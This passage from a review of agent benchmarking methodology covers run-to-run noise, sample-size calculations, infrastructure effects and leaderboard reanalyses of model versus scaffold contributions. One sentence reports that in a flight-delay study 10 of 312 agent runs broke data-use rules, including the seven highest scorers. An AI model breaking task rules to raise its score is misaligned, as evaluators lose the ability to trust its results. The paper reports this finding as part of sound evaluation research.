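Even the best case misses the 5% threshold. A second model, GLM 5.2, went from 24 tasks to 28, and its best case is weaker still, with a p-value of 0.125. The pooled results for the two models would reach the threshold if the full version lost no more than four tasks across both. According to Sengupta's logs, the mechanisms fired and prevented some regressions. This is evidence that they have some effect, but not that they add five tasks. Sengupta acknowledges that the results come from single runs and leaves the variation between runs to future work.

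A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, keeping every system's result on each one, is more flexible than McNemar's test because it works for partial scores and can also test an interaction. To test an interaction, the analyst computes the difference of differences for each task and bootstraps the average. Run noise varies independently from task to task, so the spread across tasks includes it. An analyst with task-level results from single runs can therefore detect an interaction too large to be chance, which isn't possible with the cell scores alone.

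However, one run can't reveal how much of the chance variation comes from the tasks and how much from the runs. If an agent fails a task once, its probability of success there might be zero or 60%. The most a single run offers is a ceiling. If $p_i$ is the probability of solving task $i$, $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ tasks, and the noise is independent from task to task, then the variance of the score between runs is

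$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \le \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}.$$

For an agent that solves half of 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs is at most 2.2 points.

A system's score can change with the choice of tasks, randomness between runs, unrecorded version changes, and computing resources. A paired test accounts for the first two but not the last two, because a new version or a smaller machine can affect many tasks at once in only one of the systems.

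### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and an agent's loop can magnify them. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, after which one searched a single file and eventually put its edit in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

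Smaller studies give similar results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools on images, three full reruns had standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading the same recordings with the benchmark's language-model grader gave standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 points, so the grader also adds noise. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers operations research, found a standard deviation of 6.5 points on its easy tasks over three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Repeat submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard could also provide replicates.

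Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the software to the same state before each run, and one agent's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in more depth. An agent had to improve the code that trains a predictor of flight delays. The score was the probability that the predictor ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models and ran each of the six resulting systems 52 times. Scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs of one system, while the six systems' averages lay within 0.0095 of each other. Comparisons based on three runs of each system put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences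 between scaffolds would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each system.

The replicates also suggested a possible interaction. Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0091 on average but by 0.0152 in pi, which was 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors more than in the other two scaffolds. The researchers could not have detected this difference with one run per combination of scaffold and model. But when they scored the same predictors on flights from the following year, pi's larger gain was no longer distinguishable from noise. The repeated runs had accounted for variation between runs, but not for the choice of data.

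### Versions and computing resources

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the scaffold versions and the model names, but the services hosting the models could change the underlying build without notice, and the study has no record of which build each run used. The GLM-5.3 runs also took place a day after the GLM-5.3 Flash runs, so any overnight change in the service would count as part of the larger model's gain. Alternating the two models within the same hours would have guarded against this.

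Benchmarks change as well. Some tasks download outside software, and a new release of that software can break them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that version 2.1 repaired. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958). The same agent could therefore score up to 12 points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes the largest gains to tasks that had failed because of outside changes, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified instructions.

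The best evidence on computing resources comes from an Anthropic experiment described in Segato's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. The experiment ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the loosest had no cap.

| Resource limit | Failures caused by infrastructure | Success rate |
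|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise of the baseline (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | About 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it made new solutions possible. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model, and some language models start by installing a large set of data science packages. The installation succeeds with plenty of memory but runs out under a tight limit. A language model that writes the mathematics from scratch would not have this problem. A memory limit can therefore lower one language model's score and not another's, so if the limit also differs between scaffolds, the result can look like an interaction between model and scaffold.

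The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points on 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Segato advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resources. That is sensible, but a larger gap could also come from resource differences, since scores at the extreme settings differed by 6 points.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. Its version numbers now indicate whether old results are still usable. If the first digit changes, evaluators must rerun their agents. If the second changes, regrading is enough, and if only the third changes, the old results stand.

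### Why five attempts are not five tasks

Evaluators often give an agent several attempts at each task. Two attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so they usually succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With $R$ attempts per task, treating them all as independent understates the variance of the score by a factor of

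$$1 + (R - 1)\rho.$$

The public data for Terminal-Bench 2.0 contain 52,104 attempts but only 89 tasks. For most agents, $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8. With five attempts per task, the factor is between 3 and 4.2, so an agent's 445 attempts carry about as much information as 106 to 148 attempts at separate tasks. Confidence intervals that ignore this are only about half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs in the ranking are too close to separate.

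The right interval depends on whether the claim is about new problems or only the ones tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems, where each attempt was a single reply rather than an agent run. Pooling all the attempts typically made the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

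Zhou and colleagues also found that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, because the models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. By contrast, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. But Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which reduces run noise, and Wang studied differences between two models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference, while the run noise of the two models adds up. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing two systems than for estimating one system's score.

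### Tasks and runs needed for a 5-point difference

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level. The standard error of the difference can then be at most 5 / 2.8, or about 1.8 points.

Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of the paired difference on one question is about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of questions solved. If the systems solve about half the tasks, the variance is 0.25. With one run per task, the evaluator needs

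$$N = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \times 0.25 \approx 780$$

tasks. Using separate tasks for each system would roughly double this number.

Repeated runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from run noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributes less than half as much standard error as run noise. Taking it as exactly half splits the 0.25 into 0.05 for the tasks and 0.20 for the runs. That implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs on 500 tasks, close to the median of 1.5 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. With $R$ runs per task, the requirement becomes

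$$N = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \left(0.05 + \frac{0.20}{R}\right).$$

For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks and no others, the 0.05 drops out.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed for a claim about similar tasks | Attempts per system | Tasks needed for a claim about these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 | 630 |
| 2 | 470 | 940 | 310 |
| 3 | 370 | 1,100 | 210 |
| 5 | 280 | 1,400 | 130 |
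| 10 | 220 | 2,200 | 60 |

Two runs of each system on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are enough to establish a 5-point difference, either on those tasks or on similar ones. Bjarnason and colleagues also find that two runs are enough for a 5-point difference on those tasks at the median noise level, while a 2-point difference requires 9 runs and a 1-point difference requires 36. About eight runs would establish a 5-point difference on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. No number of runs on those 89 tasks would establish it for similar tasks, because that requires about 160 tasks even with unlimited runs.

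Sengupta's design, with 52 tasks and one run, could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points, twice the observed gain. On the τ-bench slice, the difference would have had to be about 36 points. An interaction between scaffold and model is harder to detect than a difference between two systems because it combines four noisy scores. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a 5-point difference between two systems, or nearly 1,600 tasks with one run per scaffold-model combination.

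Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise, so it is better than repeating runs when a new task takes no more resources than a new attempt. Writing and checking a good task usually takes much more. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs becomes worthwhile on their benchmark once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 attempts. They also recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task, mainly because run noise can't be estimated from a single run.

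### Claims that one run can support

A single success shows that an agent can solve a task. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of solving one by luck is close to zero. One success can also refute a safety evaluator's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though a single failure can't establish that claim.

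A successful run shows what a system can do only if the success is genuine. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those 10 runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A genuine success may still be hard to repeat. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

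A single run per system is also enough to show a very large gap. Even if each figure came from one run, the gap of almost 36 points between SWE-Lego's scores in Claude Code and OpenCode would be about 14 standard errors. The interaction between scaffold and model is nearly as clear, since SWE-Lego beat its base model in mini-SWE-agent but trailed it in OpenCode. However, a mismatch in tool formats can produce a gap this large, as it did for SWE-Lego, so the evaluator has to read the logs before attributing the gap to the rest of the scaffold's design.

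Finally, many small differences in the same direction can be convincing together even if none is convincing alone. If two scaffolds were equally good, ten models would all score higher in the same one only about 0.2% of the time. Harness-Bench, a large grid with one attempt per task in each cell, can support this kind of claim, while the repeated seeds in *MedicalHarness* also allow a direct estimate of noise within cells. In the τ-bench slice, react came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good, one of them would come last for all three about one time in 16. This suggests that react is worse, but all three models attempted the same 15 tasks, and react may just be bad at those.

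## Public leaderboards reanalysed as partly filled grids

Several research groups have used public leaderboards, which hold hundreds of agent runs, to estimate how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, but their estimates conflict. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut attributes 88% of the variation in ability to the model and 8% to the scaffold, while *How good is your harness?* (2026) reports that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. Much of the conflict comes from differences in data, outcome measure and summary statistic.

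### Score ranges on SWE-bench Verified

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task-by-task results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Only 61 name a single usable model, and the researchers cleaned up the inconsistent names by hand. These 61 submissions fill 55 cells of a grid of 30 models and 34 scaffolds, about 5% of the total. An additive fit to the whole grid would have 63 parameters, more than the 55 filled cells, so the grid must split into separate groups that have no models or scaffolds in common.

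Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The range is 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (eight scaffolds) and 15.6 for GPT-4o (six scaffolds). By comparison, the scores of the top thirty submissions span 8.8 points.

That contrast is somewhat unfair, because selecting the top thirty narrows their spread and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most extreme model. The medians are more informative. The median range is 15.6 points across scaffolds with the same model and 12.0 points across models in the same scaffold.

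Five cells contain more than one submission of the same model and scaffold. The best and worst submissions in these cells differ by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 solved tasks. Based on the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, two identical runs would typically differ by only eight or nine tasks, so much of the difference probably comes from changes that the labels don't record. The 116-task gap is between submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

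Liu and colleagues point out that the median range between repeats is 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, and that the median range between scaffolds is 2.9 times as large. But ranges grow with the number of entries, and four of the five repeat cells hold only two submissions. On average, the range of nine draws from a normal distribution is about 2.6 times the range of two. Nine submissions of a single scaffold could therefore span about 14 points if they varied as much as a typical repeat pair, which is nearly half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29.8-point range.

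### An additive fit with four checks

Liu and colleagues also fitted additive model and scaffold effects to a connected core of 20 cells, covering 7 models and 10 scaffolds. The fitted effects span 47.9 points for models and 37.6 for scaffolds. The fit accounts for 98.9% of the variation between the cells' scores (R-squared = 0.989).

This sounds like strong evidence that the effects add, but the fit has 16 parameters and so only four checks. If the 20 scores were pure noise, the expected R-squared would still be

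$$\frac{16 - 1}{20 - 1} \approx 0.79.$$

Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of parameters, and here it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.989) \times \frac{19}{4} \approx 0.95.$$

The additive pattern is therefore real, but it is compatible with large interactions. Suppose one two-by-two block contains an interaction of 15 points. The additive fit can spread this over the four cells, leaving an error of only 3.8 points in each. If the scores in the core have a standard deviation of 18 points, R-squared would still be 0.99.

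### Nine tests for interactions

The same researchers tested for interactions directly in nine two-by-two blocks. For each block they computed a difference of differences and bootstrapped it over the 500 tasks. Six of the nine interactions were significant after a Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. Excluding one block that involved a simple scaffold from 2023, five of the remaining eight were significant.

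In one block, EPAM's agent beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44 tasks. In another block, EPAM's agent beat Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, an interaction of 75.5 tasks, or 15.1 points. The ranking of EPAM's agent and AutoCodeRover also reversed between models.

The nine tests overlap, so six significant results do not mean six separate interactions. For example, a full three-by-three grid contains nine two-by-two blocks, and each cell belongs to four of them, so one unusual score could make four tests significant.

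Liu and colleagues do not say whether their nine blocks lie in the 20-cell core. They probably do, because discarding models and scaffolds that appear only once cannot remove a two-by-two block. If so, at most four of the tests are independent, since the core has only four checks. But if all ten scaffolds had at least two models and EPAM's agent had its three, the core would have at least 21 cells, not 20. Either some scaffolds in the core have only one model, or the core leaves out some of the tested cells.

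A bigger weakness is that both interactions with named models depend on EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers averaged that cell's three submissions to get 263 tasks. With the lowest submission, 198, the agent's lead over SWE-agent would shrink from 95 tasks to 30, and the interaction would change from +44 to −21. The interaction with Agentless would shrink from 75.5 tasks to 10.5. The researchers also repeated the tests with each cell's best submission, and five remained significant after correction. However, their bootstrap resamples tasks and not submissions, so the p-values don't account for differences between repeat submissions. The tests are convincing evidence that these submissions' scores are not simply the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect, but much weaker evidence that the named scaffolds suit different models.

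### An item response model of the same leaderboard

Bulut analysed a later copy of the SWE-bench Verified data, with 166 runs, 111 models and 65 scaffolds. The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate the ability of test takers from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the test taker is a run of an agent and the question is a task. If $p_{aj}$ is the probability that run $a$, with model $m$ and scaffold $h$, solves task $j$, then

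$$\ln\frac{p_{aj}}{1-p_{aj}} = \alpha_m + \beta_h + \delta_a - b_j.$$

A run's ability is the sum of the model's effect $\alpha_m$, the scaffold's effect $\beta_h$ and a pair term $\delta_a$. Task $j$ has difficulty $b_j$. A run has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The pair term covers everything about a run's ability that the model and scaffold effects do not explain, so it mixes the interaction between model and scaffold with run noise and with unrecorded differences, such as a newer scaffold version or a larger number of attempts.

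The method estimates a variance for each of the three parts of ability. Their shares depend heavily on which runs go into the analysis.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
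| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Bulut distrusts the 38% scaffold share from all runs because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. The core gives a share of 14%, but it has only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the interval runs from 2% to 39%. That interval just includes 38%, so the drop from 38% to 14% could be due to chance. On the core, a test that drops the scaffold term gives p = 0.11, so the core alone does not establish that scaffolds have any average effect.

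The scaffold share also fell partly because the core happens to contain models that are very far apart in ability. The model variance rose from 1.66 in all runs to 5.11 in the core, while the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the core's model variance were 1.66 and its other two variances were unchanged, the scaffold share would be 30%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives more reliable estimates because its grid is better filled. More than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds, and the Terminal-Bench team ran many models in Terminus 2. Most runs also included five attempts per task, which averages out some of the run noise. The estimate of 8% for the scaffold has an interval of 4% to 14%.

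Bulut checked the method on simulated leaderboards with 15 models, 6 scaffolds and known effects. When pair effects were small, the estimates correlated 0.97 with the true model effects and 0.82 to 0.95 with the true scaffold effects. When pair effects were large, the correlations fell to 0.82 to 0.84 for models and 0.57 to 0.81 for scaffolds. The estimated variances were close to the true ones throughout. But the simulated grids were 30% or 60% full, whereas the full SWE-bench grid is about 2% full, so the simulation supports the results for Terminal-Bench and the core much better than it supports the 38% estimate from the full SWE-bench grid.

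The pair term is statistically necessary on both benchmarks, and a share of 4% to 9% can still matter to a user. Across all SWE-bench runs, the pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54. A positive pair effect of that size raises a system's chance of solving a task from 50% to 63%.

Errors in the data can easily inflate the pair variance. Two runs had results files that contradicted their reported scores. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, had a reported score of 69.6%, but every task in its file was marked as unsolved. Including the two runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

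Bulut also tested how well the method predicts the scores of unseen runs. For 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere, but never together, the average error was 7.4 points. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the method's error was 4.1 points for 102 runs, against 4.9 for the model's average. Knowing the scaffold added little or nothing to the accuracy of these predictions.

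### Why another study found the effects additive

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar item response model to four coding benchmarks but left out the pair term. They conclude that an agent's ability is the sum of independent model and scaffold abilities, with no need for interactions. Only the data for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 can be used to test this, because every model in the data for the other two benchmarks ran in the same scaffold.

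As evidence, they report how well the additive model predicted results they had held back. They measure this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive model reached 0.939. On Terminal-Bench, it was statistically indistinguishable from a model that gives each system its own ability.

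AUC is not very sensitive to whether model and scaffold abilities are additive, however. Ge and colleagues also tried setting an agent's ability to the larger of the two, which means a good scaffold fully makes up for a bad model, and then to the smaller, which means a good scaffold can't help a bad model at all. Both versions reached an AUC of 0.937, only 0.002 lower than adding the two abilities.

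Differences between tasks explain most of this insensitivity. Another experiment tested predictions for new combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. A baseline that knew only each task's average success rate reached an AUC of 0.852. The additive model reached 0.930, and a model that had seen the answers reached 0.949. The gap of 0.019 between the last two includes any effect of interactions, along with everything else the additive model missed.

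The three studies' findings are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Ge and colleagues found that adding the effects predicts well, Liu and colleagues found that the sum is not exact, and Bulut found that the typical departure from it is small compared with the differences between models. Each of Liu's tests measures a difference of differences, which combines four pair effects. If these are independent, the result has twice the standard deviation of one pair effect, so a few large interactions are compatible with a small pair share.

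The departures matter more when the models are close in ability. The sum works well across the leaderboards' full range, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models. But the three best models in Ge's analysis (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6) have estimated abilities of 3.66, 3.44 and 3.33. Those gaps are no larger than typical pair effects, so a good fit with a scaffold could easily reverse their order. Ge and colleagues also warn that the effects may stop being independent as companies train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

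The estimated model abilities are more trustworthy than the scaffold abilities. On Terminal-Bench, the model abilities in Ge's analysis correlated 0.974 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. Both sets of estimates used the Terminus 2 runs, but Bulut removed those runs from one set and still found a correlation of 0.95 for 25 models. Of the 72 scaffolds in Ge's analysis, 46 appear only once, and those that ran with a capable model tend to rank high. Claude Code's low rank, 65th, reflects real results, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds, but the ranks around it are too uncertain for its exact position to mean much.

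### Scaffolds that ran only their makers' models

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran their own evaluations of eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials for each system and task. Their model effects span 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 span of their scaffold effects, but they filled only half of the grid. They conclude that the scaffold matters but cannot substitute for a capable model.

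| | Terminus 2 | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | Run | Run | | |
| Three Claude models | Run | | Run | |
| Two Gemini models | Run | | | Run |

Terminus 2 connects the grid, so an additive fit can estimate every effect. The grid has 16 filled cells and the fit has 11 parameters, which leaves five checks on additivity, but each check compares models from the same company. Nobody ran a Claude or Gemini model in Codex, so these data would look the same if Codex raised the scores of GPT models and lowered those of other models. The fit would count the benefit to GPT models as Codex's main effect.

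The value of 5.2 also depends on the choice of models, which Shi and colleagues selected to span a wide range of capability, including both GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6. A study of frontier models alone would have a much smaller model range. The scaffolds, however, are all recent and competent.

Averaging over 54 benchmarks also hides some of the scaffolds' influence, because a scaffold that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another can have an average effect near zero. Shi's team looked for the main patterns in the scores of all 16 systems. The largest, general capability, accounted for 67.1% of the variation. The next accounted for 10.1% and completely separated the systems using the companies' own scaffolds from those using Terminus 2. This suggests that changing the scaffold alters both a system's average score and which benchmarks it does well on.

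A separate experiment by the same team provides weak evidence that Claude Code suits Claude best. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 especially hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus 2. Six models from other companies scored an average of 0.8 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. The evidence is weak because each system ran only once per task, Opus 4.8's gain is only four tasks, and the other six models all scored below 10%.

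Time limits may explain much of some scaffold effects. On Harbor-Index, the companies' own scaffolds (with Claude Code for the six other models) timed out on 26% of tasks, compared with 42% for Terminus 2. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap, so the slower scaffold had not made the model less able to solve the tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, official submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 are not allowed to change the time limits, so some of the scaffold variance on that leaderboard may also come from differences in speed.

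### The best scaffold and the price of a score

*How good is your harness?* uses the same leaderboard as Bulut's second analysis and claims that scaffolds matter as much as models, which seems to contradict the 88% and 8%. Both can be true, because the variance across models or scaffolds is a different quantity from the gain from picking the best one. The invented effects below, in percentage points for five models and five scaffolds, illustrate the difference.

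| | Effects | Variance | Gain of the best over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | −40, +5, +10, +12, +13 | 408 | 13 |
| Scaffolds | −12, −6, 0, +6, +12 | 72 | 12 |

The models account for 85% of the combined variance, almost entirely because one of them is very weak. Someone who uses an average scaffold and an average model would gain about as much from upgrading either. The many old and small models on real leaderboards, which nobody would now consider using, can dominate the variance in the same way. The paper also finds that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others, which agrees with the pair terms in Bulut's analysis.

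Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy than models do. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the benchmark. They first predicted each system's accuracy, in log-odds, from its benchmark and the logarithm of its price. Adding the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

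This result is about accuracy at a given price, not accuracy alone. More capable models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of their advantage. Scaffolds can also change the price. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. The scaffolds in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise differed far more in token use than in pass rate.

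The comparison also favours scaffolds. Most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can estimate a separate scaffold effect for almost every benchmark, but it estimates only one effect per model across all benchmarks. It therefore understates the importance of a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at browsing the web, while fully counting the effect of a scaffold that works well on just one benchmark.

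The switches between scaffolds are easier to interpret. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own work made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others, so an average over the two benchmarks would describe neither well.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

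Some of the disagreement disappears when the results use a common measure. The last column of this table shows the spread of scaffold effects divided by the spread of model effects. For Bulut's results, the spread is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Analysis | Data | Outcome | Measure of spread | Scaffold relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 20 cells | Percentage points | Range | 0.78 |
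| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified, all runs | Log-odds | Standard deviation | 0.85 |
| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified, core | Log-odds | Standard deviation | 0.41 |
| Bulut | Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | Log-odds | Standard deviation | 0.30 |
| Shi and colleagues | 16 systems on 54 benchmarks | Score from 0 to 1 | Range | 0.19 |
| *How good is your harness?* | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Score | Gain from picking the best | About 1 |
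| Gundlach and colleagues | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Log-odds at a given price | Added explanatory power | Above 1 |

Variance shares square the spread of the effects, which makes the smaller factor look even smaller. In Bulut's core, scaffold effects are about two-fifths as large as model effects, but their variance shares are 14% and 81%. Ranges depend on the most extreme entries, and Liu's fit had ten scaffolds and only seven models, which widens the scaffold range a little. Unlike Bulut's method, Liu's fit also doesn't apply statistical shrinkage to poorly measured effects.

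The remaining differences come largely from which systems each dataset includes. SWE-bench Verified has scaffolds from 2023 onwards, including very simple ones, while Shi's study has four recent ones. All of these ratios depend on the systems compared. For someone choosing between two frontier models and several modern scaffolds, the ratio could be higher than most in the table, because the models would be closer in performance.

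### Developers choose which pairs to submit

A scaffold's causal effect is how much the score would change if only the scaffold were swapped. Leaderboard submissions differ in much more than the scaffold. One team may spend months tuning its scaffold for a Claude model, while another connects GPT-4o to an existing program in an afternoon. Liu et al. and Bulut both say that their estimates are not causal, because teams choose models and scaffolds together. Liu et al. add that their estimated scaffold effects also include the effects of engineering effort and differences in access to models.

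A connected grid lets an analyst compare two scaffolds that ran the same model, but not hold the teams' skill or budget fixed. Scaffold labels can also be misleading. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a label, but their scores differ by up to 23 points, so "the effect of EPAM's scaffold" could refer to several different programs.

Because developers submit selectively, bad fits between model and scaffold are probably missing from the grid. If pair effects follow a normal distribution and developers submit only the better half, the variance of the submitted pair effects is only 36% of the true variance. An analyst would then underestimate how much the fit between model and scaffold matters.

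The same selection affects the prediction tests. Bulut's "unseen" pairs are runs that somebody chose to submit and the analysis then held back, so the error of 4 to 7 points is a fair guide to how well the method predicts pairs of that kind. A pair that nobody has submitted might be untested because of cost, or because the scaffold cannot read the model's tool requests. If the scaffold cannot read them, the prediction could be far too high.

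Submission rules add another kind of selection. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, since November 18, 2025, SWE-bench Verified has accepted only academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. Newer models on the leaderboard therefore tend to come with scaffolds from a different group of developers than older models do. Liu's team also had to leave out 54% of submissions because of missing labels, and those may well differ from the rest.

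The grids from Harbor and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are less vulnerable to these problems because evaluators ran the systems themselves. When Shi and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 from Terminus 2 to Codex, the swap caused the change in its score under their settings, apart from run noise, but the effect could differ for another model.

Bulut recommends that leaderboard maintainers run every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. This would connect the grid, and maintainers rather than developers would choose those pairs. It would also reveal some of the bad fits between models and scaffolds. A scaffold tuned for one of the chosen models would still have an advantage with that model, but maintainers could see whether the advantage disappeared with the others.

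## Whether a model ranking holds in other scaffolds

A ranking of models from one scaffold is more useful if the same order would appear in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well rankings hold across scaffolds, using generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this theory in a 1972 book on measuring people's behaviour. For example, a student's essay mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. The theory splits the variation in marks among these sources, then predicts how well the ranking of students would hold with other questions and examiners. In agent evaluations, models correspond to students, tasks to questions, and scaffolds to examiners.

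The result is a reliability between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{error variance}}.$$

In a ranking of models, signal is the part of the score differences that would persist with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and error is anything that could change the order. Some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold. This interaction between model and scaffold is error when ranking models, but signal when ranking systems, which are specific pairs of a model and a scaffold. The same scores can therefore have one reliability for ranking models and another for ranking systems.

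### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most of the data come from a project at Princeton. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report running 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000. They ran most benchmarks in a scaffold built for that benchmark, and three of them also in a "generalist" scaffold that uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The leaderboard has since grown, and the dataset in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* has 29,923 task results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 151 of the 438 possible cells are empty. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds each ran on only one benchmark.

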